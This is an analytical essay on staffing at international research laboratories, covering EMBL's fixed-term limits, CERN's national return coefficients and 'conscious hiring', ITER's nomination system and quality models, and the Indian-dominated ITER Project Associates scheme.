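The tribunal gives employers wide latitude over contract renewals. FICSA's *Non renewal of appointment for unsatisfactory service*, a guide from the federation of international civil servants' staff associations, explains that nobody has a right to the renewal of a fixed-term contract, but that the organization must give reasons for refusing it. The nine-year maximum is a simple reason, and every employee knows about it from the start. A refusal after five years depends on someone's opinion of the work, so it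 leaves more room for dispute.

The most instructive cases come from CERN, whose contract policy the tribunal upheld in two judgments of February 2009. A year later it ruled for an employee who had raised much the same problems. CERN had told him that it would consider him for six long-term posts and then considered him for only one. The tribunal decided the case on the principle that an authority must obey its own rules until it changes them, which gives CERN's *Tu patere legem quam ipse fecisti* (2010) its title. A time limit is therefore fairly safe from legal challenge if the laboratory applies it as written. Exceptions are most likely to cause trouble, because an employee who has to leave may ask why a colleague could stay.

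### Tony Hyman and Edith Heard

Tony Hyman's career is close to what EMBL hopes for its group leaders. He came to Heidelberg in 1993, aged about 31, to study how cells divide, and stayed until 1999. According to EMBL (2026), he then helped set up a Max Planck institute for cell biology and genetics in Dresden, as one of its first four directors. Two of the others, Kai Simons and Marino Zerial, also came from EMBL. In Dresden, Hyman and his colleagues found that some structures inside cells form as liquid droplets, and he shared the 2023 Breakthrough Prize in Life Sciences for that discovery. He returned to EMBL as director-general on 31 March 2026.

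He left after six years, before reaching the nine-year limit, for a permanent directorship and the chance to shape a new institute. The limit may have led him to look for a permanent post sooner, but that is a guess. Germany, EMBL's host and one of its member states, gained a leading cell biology institute in Dresden, while EMBL lost three of its cell biologists in a short time. His best-known work appeared about ten years after he left. EMBL's model benefits its member states more reliably than it adds to the laboratory's own discoveries.

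Edith Heard moved in the other direction, leaving EMBL in 2025 to lead the Francis Crick Institute, a biomedical research institute in London. A specialist in how cells switch genes off, she had been appointed director-general from outside EMBL, coming from Paris in 2019. The Crick also hires most of its younger group leaders for a limited time, up to twelve years. The nine-year rule had no visible part in her departure, but her move shows that a national institute can recruit the head of an intergovernmental laboratory in mid-career.

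EMBL had little time to prepare for the change. Its search for Mattaj's successor had begun in early 2016, almost three years before the planned start in January 2019. In an interview with EMBL (2016), Mattaj said the timing mattered because a director-general has most influence through the five-year scientific programme and needs to know the laboratory before planning one. After Heard left, Bork became interim director-general in March 2025, with Ewan Birney, who had worked at Hinxton since 2000, as executive director. Birney took over when Bork died. Hyman arrived nine months before a new programme was due to start, when much of the planning had already been done.

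Both interim leaders had been at EMBL for 25 years or more. A laboratory that applied the nine-year rule to everyone would have had nobody with that much experience there to appoint.

### Nationality

EMBL sets no nationality, age or gender restrictions for its group leaders. It says its founding treaty gives it wide freedom to hire from anywhere in the world. Its personnel come from more than 90 countries, but in 2022 it had 27 member states and two associate members, so more than 60 of those countries paid no membership contributions. CERN, by contrast, reserves most of its staff posts for nationals of its member and associate states.

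Being free to hire from any country gives EMBL more candidates, which is especially useful because it must replace people so often. It needs about nine group and team leaders a year. A search limited to a fixed list of countries might still fill these posts, but it would exclude many strong applicants from countries such as the United States, China and India.

Turnover helps to make this openness acceptable to the governments that fund EMBL. If an Indian biologist spends nine years in Heidelberg and then becomes a professor in Vienna, Austria benefits even though no Austrian held the post. A small member state is less sure to benefit. The figure of 81 per cent covers all the members together, so Estonia, for example, cannot tell from it whether any scientists moved there.

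## National quotas and national balance in hiring

EMBL may hire a group leader from any country, but CERN and ITER must consider a candidate's nationality because the states that fund them expect some of the jobs in return. Many scientists fear that considering nationality leads to weaker hires. Whether it does depends partly on the rule, because some rules exclude strong candidates and others hardly change who gets the job.

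### Quotas, targets, limits and nominations

A national quota reserves a fixed number or share of posts for one country's nationals. If a laboratory reserves twenty posts for Germans and finds only nineteen good German candidates, it must leave one post empty or hire a weaker candidate.

Missing a target has no automatic effect on any vacancy. CERN had such a target until the end of 2025, meant to break up "nationality clusters", which its *25 by ’25 initiative* defines as cases where one nationality exceeds 25 per cent of a department or of a group within it. Over five years, the clusters within departments became fewer and smaller.

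For staff posts, CERN considers almost exclusively nationals of its member and associate member states. ITER is stricter. *Working for ITER International Organization*, a page by the European domestic agency, Fusion for Energy, states that only citizens of the seven ITER members may apply. Unlike CERN, ITER also uses nomination, in which a member's own agency decides which of its nationals' applications the laboratory will see.

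The basic rules of CERN and ITER put competence first and contain no national quotas. CERN's staff rules tell the director-general to appoint people of the highest competence and integrity and, subject to that, to strive for "as fair a distribution as possible" of nationalities and genders. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006), in the Official Journal of the European Union, requires appointment on the basis of qualifications, "taking into account an adequate distribution of posts among the Members". Neither text defines "fair" or "adequate", so the member states argue about numbers.

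### The return coefficient

The number they argue about most is the return coefficient:

return coefficient = country's share of the staff ÷ country's share of the budget

A country's coefficient is its share of CERN's staff divided by its share of the budget. In 2024 Germany paid about 20 per cent of the budget and its nationals made up about 6 per cent of the staff, so its coefficient was 0.30. Britain paid about 15 per cent and had about 7 per cent of the staff, so its coefficient was 0.49 when calculated from unrounded shares. France's coefficient was 2.72. Since France pays about 13 per cent of the budget, roughly 35 per cent of the staff must be French.

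Evrard (2025) listed the coefficients for every member and associate member in *Careers and attractiveness / retention of talent at CERN*, a talk to a conference of staff associations. The table gives a selection.

| Country | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Norway | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Denmark | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Sweden | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Netherlands | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| United Kingdom | 0.50 | 0.49 |
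| Spain | 0.93 | 1.04 |
| Italy | 1.19 | 1.28 |
| Switzerland | 2.02 | 2.08 |
| Portugal | 1.93 | 2.25 |
| Greece | 1.92 | 2.61 |
| France | 2.71 | 2.72 |

The first six countries in the table pay about 46 per cent of CERN's budget and supply about 17 per cent of its staff. The CERN Staff Association told member states in 2020 that this imbalance had been growing for twenty years.

One country's share of the staff can grow only if other countries' shares shrink. Giving Germany a balanced share therefore means fewer posts for the French, Greeks and Portuguese, and no arrangement can satisfy every country unless the budget grows.

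The coefficient is also crude. For small countries it fluctuates widely, because one or two people can change it a lot. Estonia's rose from zero to 0.27 in 2024, probably because one person joined. The coefficient can also change when no staff join or leave, because budget contributions follow national income. Greece's rise from 1.92 to 2.61 may reflect more Greek staff, a smaller Greek share of the budget, or both.

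The coefficient counts a technician and a head of department equally, and it leaves out visiting users. German institutes have more users at CERN than those of any member state except Italy. Germany therefore gets much more science out of CERN than you would expect from its coefficient of 0.30, though its engineers get few of the jobs.

The closest CERN comes to a quota is its limit on appointing nationals of associate members, which pay reduced contributions. Its recruitment policy bases the limit on each state's share of the budget. Yet Ukraine stood at 1.79 in 2024 and Lithuania at 1.40, so CERN evidently does not apply the limit as a strict ceiling on headcount.

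Even a determined effort would change the coefficients slowly. CERN's recruits in 2025 amounted to about 8 per cent of its staff. If a fifth of all recruits from now on were German and people of every nationality left at the same rate, Germans would make up about 14 per cent of the staff after ten years, and Germany's coefficient would still be about 0.7.

### Conscious hiring at CERN

In April 2024 Fabiola Gianotti, then CERN's director-general, said the laboratory could no longer treat national balance as a long-term aspiration because several underrepresented states had openly declared that their support for its future "might be contingent upon an improvement in their personnel returns". *Conscious hiring at CERN* (Purvis, 2024) quotes her to explain to managers why they should change how they recruit. The states' support mattered most for the Future Circular Collider, a proposed successor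 to the LHC about 91 kilometres around, which CERN cannot build without its council's approval and a great deal of its members' money. The threat was credible because these countries already pay almost half the budget.

CERN answered with a package of measures it calls "conscious hiring". Bello, in *Strengthening our diverse workforce while upholding excellence*, set them out as CERN's director for finance and human resources, and they affect each stage of a vacancy:

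- **Notice:** CERN no longer requires candidates to be proficient in both English and French on arrival. Recruits commit themselves to improving their weaker language instead.
- **Longlist and shortlist:** The head of department must approve a list that is not diverse enough.
- **Interviews:** The department invites candidates from under-represented states, and at most half of those it interviews may come from over-represented ones.
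- **Decision:** The director-general must approve certain professional appointments from nationalities that already form a cluster.

Posts that require local knowledge, for example of French or Swiss legislation, are exempt from all these rules. Departments have to identify these posts in advance, and the director responsible for the sector signs the list.

Bello stressed that CERN applies neither quotas nor positive or negative discrimination. That is accurate about the final choice, since CERN reserves no posts. But CERN does limit candidates from over-represented states to half of those interviewed, and a Portuguese engineer who misses an interview for this reason may see little difference between that limit and a quota. The limit is often stricter than half in practice, because CERN interviews only a little over three people for each appointment. If it interviews three, only one can come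 from an over-represented state, since two would be two-thirds.

The lists that classify states by national balance are crude. Purvis named eight poorly balanced states (the Czech Republic, Germany, Denmark, the United Kingdom, Israel, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden) and eight over-represented ones (Belgium, Bulgaria, Switzerland, France, Greece, Italy, Poland and Portugal). Poland, whose coefficient was 1.19 in 2024, is in the same group as France, at 2.72, while Romania, at 0.69, is in neither.

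The proposed guidelines went further for students and graduates. The manager would identify the most suitable woman, the most suitable man and the most suitable person from a poorly balanced state, then choose among them. A manager who chose someone who was neither a woman nor from a poorly balanced state would have to justify it in writing. In effect this is a mild preference, since the only extra requirement for choosing an Italian man over a Dutch man is the written justification.

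Purvis's presentation, which covered plans for the department that looks after CERN's site and buildings, warned of slower recruitment, the loss of good candidates during the delay and token invitations to people with no real chance. It also urged departments to be honest about which posts were really open, with no internal candidate in mind. This implies that managers sometimes advertise a post when they already know whom they want. Inviting a Swedish candidate to interview for such a post improves the statistics but gives the candidate no real chance of getting the job.

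The staff association agrees that the imbalance exists but dislikes some of the remedies. According to Evrard, it opposes quotas and "bashing" of any member state, wants excellence to remain the main criterion and thinks good salaries and benefits are the best incentive. This position partly reflects its role representing employees, but it has a point about pay, which is a likely reason why engineers from rich countries stay away. Rules about interview lists can't attract people who don't want the job, though management's measures do cost far less than a general pay rise.

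The first results are favourable but vague. Bello reported a significant increase in applicants from Germany, Israel, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom. Verth (2025), in *Report by the Chair of TREF*, reported that after a year, hires from several poorly balanced states had risen among staff, graduates and students. She attributed the rise to more applications from those states and a higher proportion of applications that led to an appointment, but gave no figures for either.

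The two reasons have different implications for quality. More applications give the boards more candidates to choose from. A higher success rate could mean that outreach had found better candidates or that the new rules had removed some of their competitors, and only the boards' assessments could show which.

The member states also disagree about what balance is. In May 2025 TREF, CERN's forum on employment conditions, set up the first working group in its history to propose a definition of "balanced personnel returns" and examine the statistics. The group met four times, and nearly all the member states took part. According to *Report by the Chair of TREF* (Verth, 2026), it found that the difficulties differ from one state to another, and it made twelve recommendations to the management and three to TREF itself.

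By June the management had replied. Verth's next *Report by the Chair of TREF* (2026) says the management committed to keeping CERN's job offers attractive and promoting them better in the states concerned, with statistics on several recommendations to follow in October 2026. She also mentioned signs that conscious hiring was helping recruitment from the under-represented states. The working group does not seem to have pushed CERN towards formal quotas, and the management's reply relies mostly on attracting more applicants.

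### How ITER's members nominate applicants

ITER's founders began with something much closer to a quota. The June 2005 agreement that settled a long dispute over whether to build the machine in France or Japan also set each party's share of the costs and staff. According to *France Designated as ITER Site* (2005), Europe, as host, would pay half the construction cost and provide 40 per cent of the staff, while Japan would pay 10 per cent and provide 20 per cent. The other four parties would each pay 10 per cent and provide 10 per cent. Physics Today's *Deal Puts ITER in Europe, Compensates Japan* (2005) described Japan's extra staff share, which came out of Europe's, as compensation. In CERN's terms, the parties had promised Japan a coefficient of 2 and Europe one of 0.8.

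India then joined and the cost shares changed. The agreement's article on staff contains no national percentages. The table takes the current cost shares from the ITER Organization's *ITER Members* and the staff and recruitment figures from the ITER Organization's *2025 Report on Human Resources*.

| Member | Share of construction cost | Staff at end of 2025 | Share of staff | Return coefficient | Nominated applications in 2025 | Newcomers in 2025 |
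|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 45.6% | 684 | 62.6% | 1.37 | 2,147 | 18 |
| Russia | 9.1% | 103 | 9.4% | 1.03 | 308 | 11 |
| China | 9.1% | 100 | 9.2% | 1.01 | 253 | 6 |
| South Korea | 9.1% | 73 | 6.7% | 0.74 | 109 | 6 |
| Japan | 9.1% | 58 | 5.3% | 0.58 | 142 | 12 |
| United States | 9.1% | 42 | 3.8% | 0.42 | 31 | 5 |
| India | 9.1% | 19 | 1.7% | 0.19 | 396 | 0 |

These coefficients are not strictly comparable with CERN's, because CERN's members contribute mainly in cash and ITER's mainly in components. The table also leaves out lent staff, most of whom are Indian. Still, the differences are large. If staff numbers were proportional to contributions, each of the six smaller contributors would have about 99 staff. India is 80 short of that and the United States 57 short, while Europe has about 186 more than its share.

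Japan's government won a promise of a fifth of ITER's staff posts in 2005, but twenty years later Japan has a twentieth. An agreed share of posts does not help a country if its engineers would rather stay at home or their employers will not let them go. However, a fifth of new staff in 2025 were Japanese, so Japan's share may be rising.

Candidates apply to ITER through its website and name the ITER member they belong to. Those with two eligible nationalities may choose either. According to ITER Organization's *Recruitment FAQs*, the choice is final after appointment unless the person formally gives up the chosen nationality. For example, a Franco-American hired as an American cannot later be counted as French in the statistics while still a US citizen.

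The application then goes to that member's domestic agency, and only applications the agency "nominates" reach the selection board. According to ITER Organization's *Recruitment process*, the board has four or five members and interviews each chosen candidate by video link for 40 or 50 minutes. Some candidates also take written tests or have a follow-up interview. The director-general makes the final decision.

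Hiring takes about half a year or longer from the advertisement to the first day at work, which is a long time for an engineer with another offer.

Nominees' chances of being hired vary widely between ITER members. In 2025 about one in six Americans nominated by their agency joined ITER, compared with one in twelve Japanese and one in 119 Europeans. Non-European nominees as a group succeeded at almost four times the European rate. In 2022 people from outside the EU made up 30 per cent of applicants and 42 per cent of newcomers, so their success rate was only about 1.7 times that of Europeans. Their share of appointments had already begun to rise, from 34.7 per cent in 2020 to 40.9 per cent in 2022, according to the ITER Organization.

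One explanation is that ITER gives growing weight to nationality. It has made attracting and keeping under-represented talent a priority since 2023, and between 2022 and 2025 the share of non-EU newcomers rose much faster than the share of non-EU applicants. A second explanation is that agencies filter applications differently. An agency that sends 31 people may already have removed the weaker ones, while one that sends 2,147 has probably removed few. The two effects are hard to separate because ITER's figures do not show how many people the agencies turned away. The nominated applications in the table add up exactly to the total ITER reports.

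India does not fit either explanation neatly. It has the lowest coefficient, and its agency nominated 396 applications, more than any other agency except Europe's, but nobody was hired. About six of its few staff left in the same year. ITER may give weight to national balance, but it does not apply it as an automatic quota.

Under the nomination system, unlike under a limit on eligibility, a domestic agency might be slow to forward the application of someone it would like to keep or hire. Each agency needs good engineers of its own to procure the parts its country has promised. No public evidence shows that any agency has delayed an application for this reason, but outsiders could not easily tell. Agencies may also help recruitment, since they know which employers and universities in their country are serious.

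The drawback of ITER's limit on eligibility is easier to identify. The United Kingdom left the project after Brexit, so a British engineer without another eligible nationality cannot apply. Britain hosted the Joint European Torus, a tokamak near Oxford that operated for forty years until the end of 2023, and the tokamak's staff had some of the most relevant experience in the world. ITER has kept a few Britons it hired earlier.

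### Whether balance lowers quality

The argument that national balance produces a weaker staff holds only if a laboratory without nationality rules would choose the best people, the rules exclude some of those people, and their replacements are noticeably worse.

CERN's record casts doubt on the idea that managers who can choose freely pick the best candidates. Until 2024 many of its job notices required two languages on arrival, which favoured people from France and the French-speaking parts of Switzerland and Belgium over, for example, a Norwegian magnet engineer with excellent English. If managers sometimes advertise posts with an internal candidate in mind, the competition for those posts is not open. France's coefficient is also nine times Germany's, a gap better explained by distance, language, pay and knowing someone who already works there than by a difference in engineering talent.

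The cost of excluding candidates can be estimated with a simple model. Assume that the ability of applicants follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that the laboratory always recognizes the best one. If φ is the density of that distribution and Φ the proportion of people below a given level, the expected ability of the best of n applicants, in standard deviations above the mean, is

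E(n) = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

If applicants' ability is normally distributed, the best of 100 applicants, about the number CERN had per vacancy in 2025, is expected to be 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The figure is 2.25 for 50 applicants and 1.54 for 10. Losing half of the 100 applicants at random therefore lowers the expected winner's ability by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is a real but small loss. About six people in a thousand would be better than the expected winner from 100 applicants, and about twelve in a thousand would be better than the expected winner from 50. Losing nine-tenths of the applicants lowers the expected winner's ability by almost a whole standard deviation, and about 62 people in a thousand would then be better than the person hired.

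In this model, a quota on a particular post greatly lowers the expected ability of the person hired. If five of the 100 applicants are German and the post must go to a German, expected ability falls to 1.16. A quota across a whole year's recruitment lowers it much less, because a laboratory that must hire twenty Germans for more than 200 posts can hire them where a German is the best candidate or a close second.

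Under these assumptions, CERN's limit on interviews does not exclude the best applicant. Suppose 70 applicants come from over-represented states and 30 from elsewhere, and the department may interview one of the 70 and two of the 30. It invites the best of each group, so the best of all 100 is certain to be interviewed. The director-general could still refuse to appoint that person, and the staff association would be right to object if this happened often.

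Real selection is much less accurate, because application forms and short interviews give a noisy measure of how well someone will do the job. If the correlation between the measure and true ability is 0.5, the expected ability of the person hired is half what perfect selection would give, or 1.25 standard deviations above the average applicant with 100 applicants and 1.12 with 50. Halving the pool therefore lowers expected ability by only 0.13 standard deviations. A laboratory could make up for this by raising the correlation from 0.50 to about 0.56, perhaps with a practical test or a longer interview. For many posts, then, choosing more carefully matters more than doubling the number of applicants.

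However, because the ranking of applications is noisy, the person who would have done best in the job may have only the second-best application among the 70, so the limit on interviews would exclude them. How often this happens depends on how much interviews add to the written applications.

In the model, restrictions do most harm when a vacancy attracts few applicants. CERN averages 100 per vacancy, but a post for a specialist in superconducting magnets might attract ten plausible people. Losing half of those lowers the expected quality of the best candidate by 0.38 of a standard deviation, instead of 0.26. Rare skills are therefore a good reason for exemptions. CERN's policy allows the director-general to admit a candidate from outside the membership when the market in the member states lacks the skill. The exemptions from conscious hiring are based on local knowledge and an early need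 for both languages, although the civil engineering department also allowed exceptions in specific cases.

Outreach has the opposite effect. If a laboratory finds another 100 applicants as good as the first 100, whatever countries they come from, the expected quality of the best applicant rises from 2.51 to 2.75. That gain roughly equals the loss from halving a pool of 100. Advertising in Germany and Sweden and no longer requiring a second language should improve both balance and quality, at least if the new applicants are as good as the existing ones.

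That condition may not hold. An engineer with a well-paid permanent job in Munich is less likely to apply to CERN than a similar engineer in Athens, so the Germans who do apply may be weaker than German engineers in general. They may, however, be unusually keen on particle physics. If the first effect is stronger, favouring German applicants lowers the quality of hires more than the model predicts, and the laboratory would do better to change whatever deters the others from applying.

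ITER's recruitment outside Europe has grown quickly, so its staff ratings offer a very rough check on whether wider recruitment affects performance. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of staff whom managers rated as outstanding rose from 10.8 to 11.9 per cent, and the share rated as underperforming rose from 2.0 to 2.8 per cent. Neither change is much evidence either way, because a few dozen recruits could hardly affect ratings that cover the whole staff, and managers rarely give anyone a bad rating.

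The model also leaves out a benefit. If balanced hiring helps to persuade Germany and Britain to pay for a new collider, the laboratory will have an instrument that attracts thousands of scientists. That might be worth a small loss in some staff appointments, though the trade would look much worse if the states refused to fund the collider anyway.

### The United Nations and the European Union

Other international secretariats have faced the same demands for longer. The UN Charter makes efficiency, competence and integrity the paramount consideration in hiring, and also requires due regard to recruiting on as wide a geographical basis as possible. For many of its professional posts, the UN calculates a "desirable range" for each country. Its formula, in use since the late 1980s, gives membership a weight of 40 per cent, financial contribution 55 and population 5. Even the poorest state therefore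 has a claim to some posts, whereas CERN's coefficient depends on contributions alone. The UN also runs an entrance examination for young professionals that is open only to nationals of countries with too few staff. This severely restricts the pool, but candidates must still pass the examination.

The European Union's institutions may not reserve posts for any nationality, and they have not achieved national balance. The Brussels Times' *EU institutions need to improve workforce management, says new report* described a European Court of Auditors audit that found the imbalances the Commission had reported in 2018 persisted. Germany, the Netherlands, Austria, Poland and Sweden were significantly under-represented. Belgium, where most of the institutions are, exceeded its guiding rate by 550 per cent. Among new recruits to the starting administrative grades, the greatest imbalances involved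 Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden, Poland and the Czech Republic.

Most of these countries are also on CERN's list of poorly balanced states. The EU recruits many of its officials through open competitions with examinations, while CERN uses selection boards for individual vacancies, and the two require quite different skills. If Germans, Dutch, Swedes and Czechs are scarce in both places, the main cause is probably the alternatives they have at home rather than prejudice among CERN's managers. Similarly, the large Belgian and French shares reflect how little local people have to give up. Changing which candidates are interviewed would then do less than its supporters hope.

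Poland counts as under-represented in Brussels, where the benchmark is population, but over-represented at CERN, where the benchmark is financial contribution. Populous countries with moderate incomes will tend to show the same pattern even if their citizens apply to both at the same rate. States that help to fund a new laboratory have an interest in whichever measure gives them more posts, which may be why CERN's working group began with a definition.

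These figures don't measure how well the people in the posts do their work. CERN is well placed to study this because conscious hiring changed its rules at a known date. It could compare people hired just before and just after the change, in the same grades and professions, on their performance ratings and how many win an indefinite contract. The first staff who arrived under the new rules will reach the end of their five-year contracts around 2030.

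## Staff lent by their home institutions

India has only 19 people on ITER's staff, but another 152 Indians were there at the end of 2025 as Project Associates, whom home institutes lend to the project and continue to employ. Together they outnumber the nationals of any other member outside Europe. Lending gives a laboratory access to people it could not or would not hire, but it also gives their employers a say in who comes.

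### What secondment means

In a secondment, an employer lends a staff member to another organization for a fixed period. The person stays under contract with the employer, works under the borrower's direction, and expects to return. CERN's users also keep their jobs at their home institutes, but they come to do their own institute's research, so CERN does not direct it. The table compares users with the two kinds of staff lent to ITER.

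| | User at CERN | Seconded staff at ITER | ITER Project Associate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays the salary | Home institute | Home employer; ITER may add an allowance | Home institute; ITER may pay it back and add an allowance |
| Who gives instructions | Home institute and the experiment | ITER's director-general and managers | ITER's managers, within an agreed list of tasks |
| Who judges performance | Home institute | ITER, and the home employer must use its reports when setting pay | Home institute; ITER sends feedback only if the agreement provides for it |
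| Where the person goes afterwards | Remains at the home institute throughout | Home employer | Home institute |

ITER's founding agreement, whose text accompanies the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006), provides for a staff of direct employees and people seconded by the members. A member can count the people it seconds as an in-kind contribution, as it can with equipment such as magnets.

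Under the staff regulations of the ITER Organization (2012), the member's domestic agency signs an agreement with ITER that fixes the duties of each person on loan, the length of the loan and the disciplinary procedure. ITER evaluates the person and sends the evaluations to the agency. The home employer must take them into account when it sets the person's pay, and must tell the director-general each year what it decided.

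The associate scheme has no such requirement, so promotion for an engineer who does excellent work at ITER may depend on a manager thousands of kilometres away who has seen none of that work.

### Whom a lender sends

A home institution loses a person's work while they are on loan, and it loses more if the person is good. It therefore has a reason to send its best people only if it gains enough knowledge, influence or credit in return. Otherwise it will send whoever it can spare.

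A simple model makes the condition exact. Suppose an employee's work is worth *a* to the lender over the period of the loan. The lender gives up that work. If the person comes back, which happens with probability *r*, the lender gains knowledge worth *ka*. It also gains influence or credit worth *ca* whether or not the person returns, and the borrower may pay it a fixed sum *p*. The lender's net gain is

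G(a) = (rk + c − 1)a + p

If rk + c is greater than 1, the gain rises with ability, so the lender should send its best people. If it is less than 1, the lender should send the weakest person the borrower will accept.

Suppose an institute has a strong engineer whose work is worth 100 and an average one whose work is worth 60. An engineer who returns from a loan brings back knowledge worth one and a half times the work lost, and the institute expects no credit or influence. If four out of five people return, the institute gains 20 on average by lending the strong engineer and 12 by lending the average one, so it lends the strong one. If only half return, it would lose 25 on the strong engineer and 15 on the average one, so it lends neither. If half return but the borrower pays 20 for either engineer, the institute gains 5 by lending the average one and still loses 5 on the strong one. A flat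 payment can therefore lead an institute to lend its average staff but keep its strong ones. Reimbursing actual salaries works slightly better, because strong people usually earn more.

The argument assumes that the absence harms the lender and that the lender controls who goes, and either assumption may be wrong. The absence may do little harm if the borrower pays the salary, or if the lender has just finished a large project and has engineers with little to do. The lender may not control who goes, because a strong employee who wants to leave can threaten to resign, and many employers would rather lend such a person than lose them. A strong employee may also refuse to go, for fear of missing a promotion.

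The lender must also know which of its people are good. It usually does, because it has watched its engineers work for years, while ITER's selection boards interview candidates for staff posts for less than an hour. This knowledge is the main reason to borrow staff. Finally, the lender must have a use for what the person learns. An institute with no fusion programme of its own gains little from an engineer who knows how to assemble a tokamak.

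Britain's contribution to the wartime atomic bomb project fits the argument well. From late 1943 it lent about twenty scientists, including some of its best physicists, to the American laboratory at Los Alamos. In 1946 the US Congress stopped the sharing of nuclear secrets, so Britain had to rely heavily on what its people remembered. One of them, William Penney, led the team that built the British bomb, which was tested in 1952.

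The American armed services had the opposite incentive when they lent officers to the Joint Staff, which worked for all of them. An officer posted there did little for the service that had trained him, and many officers thought these posts harmed their careers. Congress concluded that the services were keeping their best officers for themselves. In the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, it made a joint posting a condition of promotion to general or admiral, with some exceptions. It also set the services the objective of promoting officers on the Joint Staff at least as often as those at their own headquarters. These rules in effect raised the credit in the model. They also gave Congress a way to check the result, because promotion rates show how the lender rates the people it sends.

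### How ITER's associate scheme works

ITER now has very few staff who are seconded in the sense of its founding agreement. It had 13 at the end of 2021, all from the European Commission according to the definitions in its *Report on Human Resources 2021*. The number had fallen to seven by the end of 2024 and five by the end of 2025.

Associates largely took their place. Bernard Bigot, then ITER's director-general, created the associate scheme in 2015, according to the ITER Organization's *ITER Project Associates*, and the first four associates arrived at the end of 2016. There were 209 at the end of 2020 and 244 a year later, close to the target of 250.

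The scheme's rules changed several times, according to the change log in its governing document, *ITER Project Associates* (Frentz, 2023). The first version dates from July 2015. A revision in January 2016 allowed ITER to compensate the home institute for the salary, and a complete rewrite followed in November, just before the first associates came. This sequence suggests that institutes were reluctant to lend people at their own expense, though the scheme may simply have needed a year to set up.

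A loan now begins when a unit at ITER that needs someone drafts a description of the work, which ITER publishes as a call open to all its members. Interested institutes propose named employees and state which costs they want ITER to cover. ITER chooses among the proposals, then signs an agreement with the institute and a form for each person.

The home institute pays the salary and social contributions throughout, and ITER may reimburse it for these and some administrative costs, up to a limit that ITER sets. ITER can also pay the associate up to €5,000 a month, depending on family situation, expertise and how much higher the cost of living is in France than in the place the person came from. A member may instead lend people free of charge, and what it spends on them may reduce the cash it owes ITER.

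The number of associates fell to 204 by the end of 2023. That October, ITER raised the limit on the allowance and allowed it to run for up to two years beyond the normal maximum of four. There were 218 associates at the end of 2024 and 219 at the end of 2025. The recovery is what one would expect if money and time matter to home institutions, but it is too small to prove much.

Some of the rules guard against abuse. A private firm can lend people only if it is already involved in the project, and it must normally have employed them for at least a year. Otherwise, a firm could hire engineers solely to place them at ITER and charge for them. During the two extra years, the firm may not compete for ITER contracts linked to the associate's work. In the model, an agency that supplies staff for a fee gains only the fee, so it would have no reason to send its best people.

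In 2025 ITER published 52 calls for associates and received 245 applications from home institutes, fewer than five per call, compared with about 45 for each staff appointment. In the selection model used earlier for national quotas, the best of five random applicants is about 1.2 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 45 is about 2.2 above.

But the strength of the candidates depends mostly on whom the home institutes choose to propose. If each institute proposes the best of ten suitable employees, five proposals are drawn from fifty people, and ITER should do about as well as with an open competition. If each proposes the person it can most easily spare, ITER may do worse than it would with five ordinary applications.

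### What the scheme offers India

India has dominated the scheme almost from the start. Swarajya's *Not on the Money*, a 2020 article about India's low staff numbers at ITER, reported that the country already had 116 associates. India has had between 150 and 160 in every later year for which ITER has published a breakdown, while the combined number from all other members fell from 93 in 2021 to 67 in 2025.

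Counting the associates greatly changes the national balance. The table shows each member's coefficient recalculated with them included in the staff at the end of 2025, using figures from the ITER Organization.

| Member | Staff | Associates | Coefficient, staff only | Coefficient, staff and associates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 684 | 25 | 1.37 | 1.19 |
| Russia | 103 | 16 | 1.03 | 1.00 |
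| China | 100 | 15 | 1.01 | 0.96 |
| South Korea | 73 | 6 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Japan | 58 | 5 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| United States | 42 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| India | 19 | 152 | 0.19 | 1.43 |

Counting associates with staff moves India from the least represented member to the most represented. This overstates India's position, however, because associates have neither the status of staff nor the protection of an ITER contract. The Indian government seems willing to count them together. Narendra Modi visited the site in February 2025, and narendramodi.in's *Prime Minister Narendra Modi and President of France jointly visit ITER Facility* gives the number of Indian scientists and associates as around 200.

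Training is the most obvious benefit to India. India has small tokamaks at the Institute for Plasma Research in Gujarat, which also houses its domestic agency for ITER, and it hopes to build larger ones. Members can use ITER's inventions for their own fusion research whether or not they lend anyone, but they cannot get the experience of assembling the machine from documents. Of the 219 associates from all members, 174 work in the department that is building it.

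The loan also suits the engineers. An engineer at an Indian public institute usually has a permanent job with a pension. Taking a staff contract at ITER may mean resigning, but an associate keeps the job and receives an allowance that can exceed the salary. This can't be the whole explanation, since many Indians would evidently accept a staff post. The Indian agency made many nominations for staff posts in 2025, but none led to an appointment.

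ITER has its own reasons to prefer borrowing people to hiring them. In 2025 its labour costs were about €142,000 per staff member, excluding its internal tax on salaries. An associate's monthly allowance costs at most €60,000 a year, so borrowing is cheaper as long as the salary and other costs it reimburses stay below about €80,000. Indian public salaries are well under that. The council also limits staff to 1,170, according to the ITER Organization's *Report on Human Resources 2024*. Associates don't count towards that limit, and without them ITER could add fewer than a hundred people.

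The same cost comparison may explain why the United States lends nobody, although ITER has agreements with institutes in every member. American engineers are expensive, and reimbursing their salaries could easily cost more than hiring staff. Europeans can apply for the staff posts, and most who take them live closer to home than Americans would.

None of this shows whether India sends its best engineers. ITER publishes performance ratings for its staff, but for associates its annual reports give only numbers, nationality, sex and department. ITER approves every loan and could choose other people, so its steady demand for Indian associates is weak evidence that they do the job well. But it would probably keep borrowing competent, inexpensive engineers even if they were not among India's best.

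ITER and the lenders could answer the question with records they already have. They could compare the promotions of returning associates with those of similar colleagues who stayed at home, as Congress required for the Joint Staff. ITER could also publish how often it asks an institute to replace someone early, and how many associates stay for the extra two years. Frentz mentions replacement at ITER's request as an exception to the one-year employment rule, so it has presumably happened or seemed likely.

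### Lent staff at CERN and the European Commission

CERN also has project associates, who work on a particular project under an agreement between CERN and their home institute. At the end of 2025 they equalled only about 4 per cent of its staff, compared with 20 per cent at ITER. CERN needs fewer of them because its users supply labour for the detectors.

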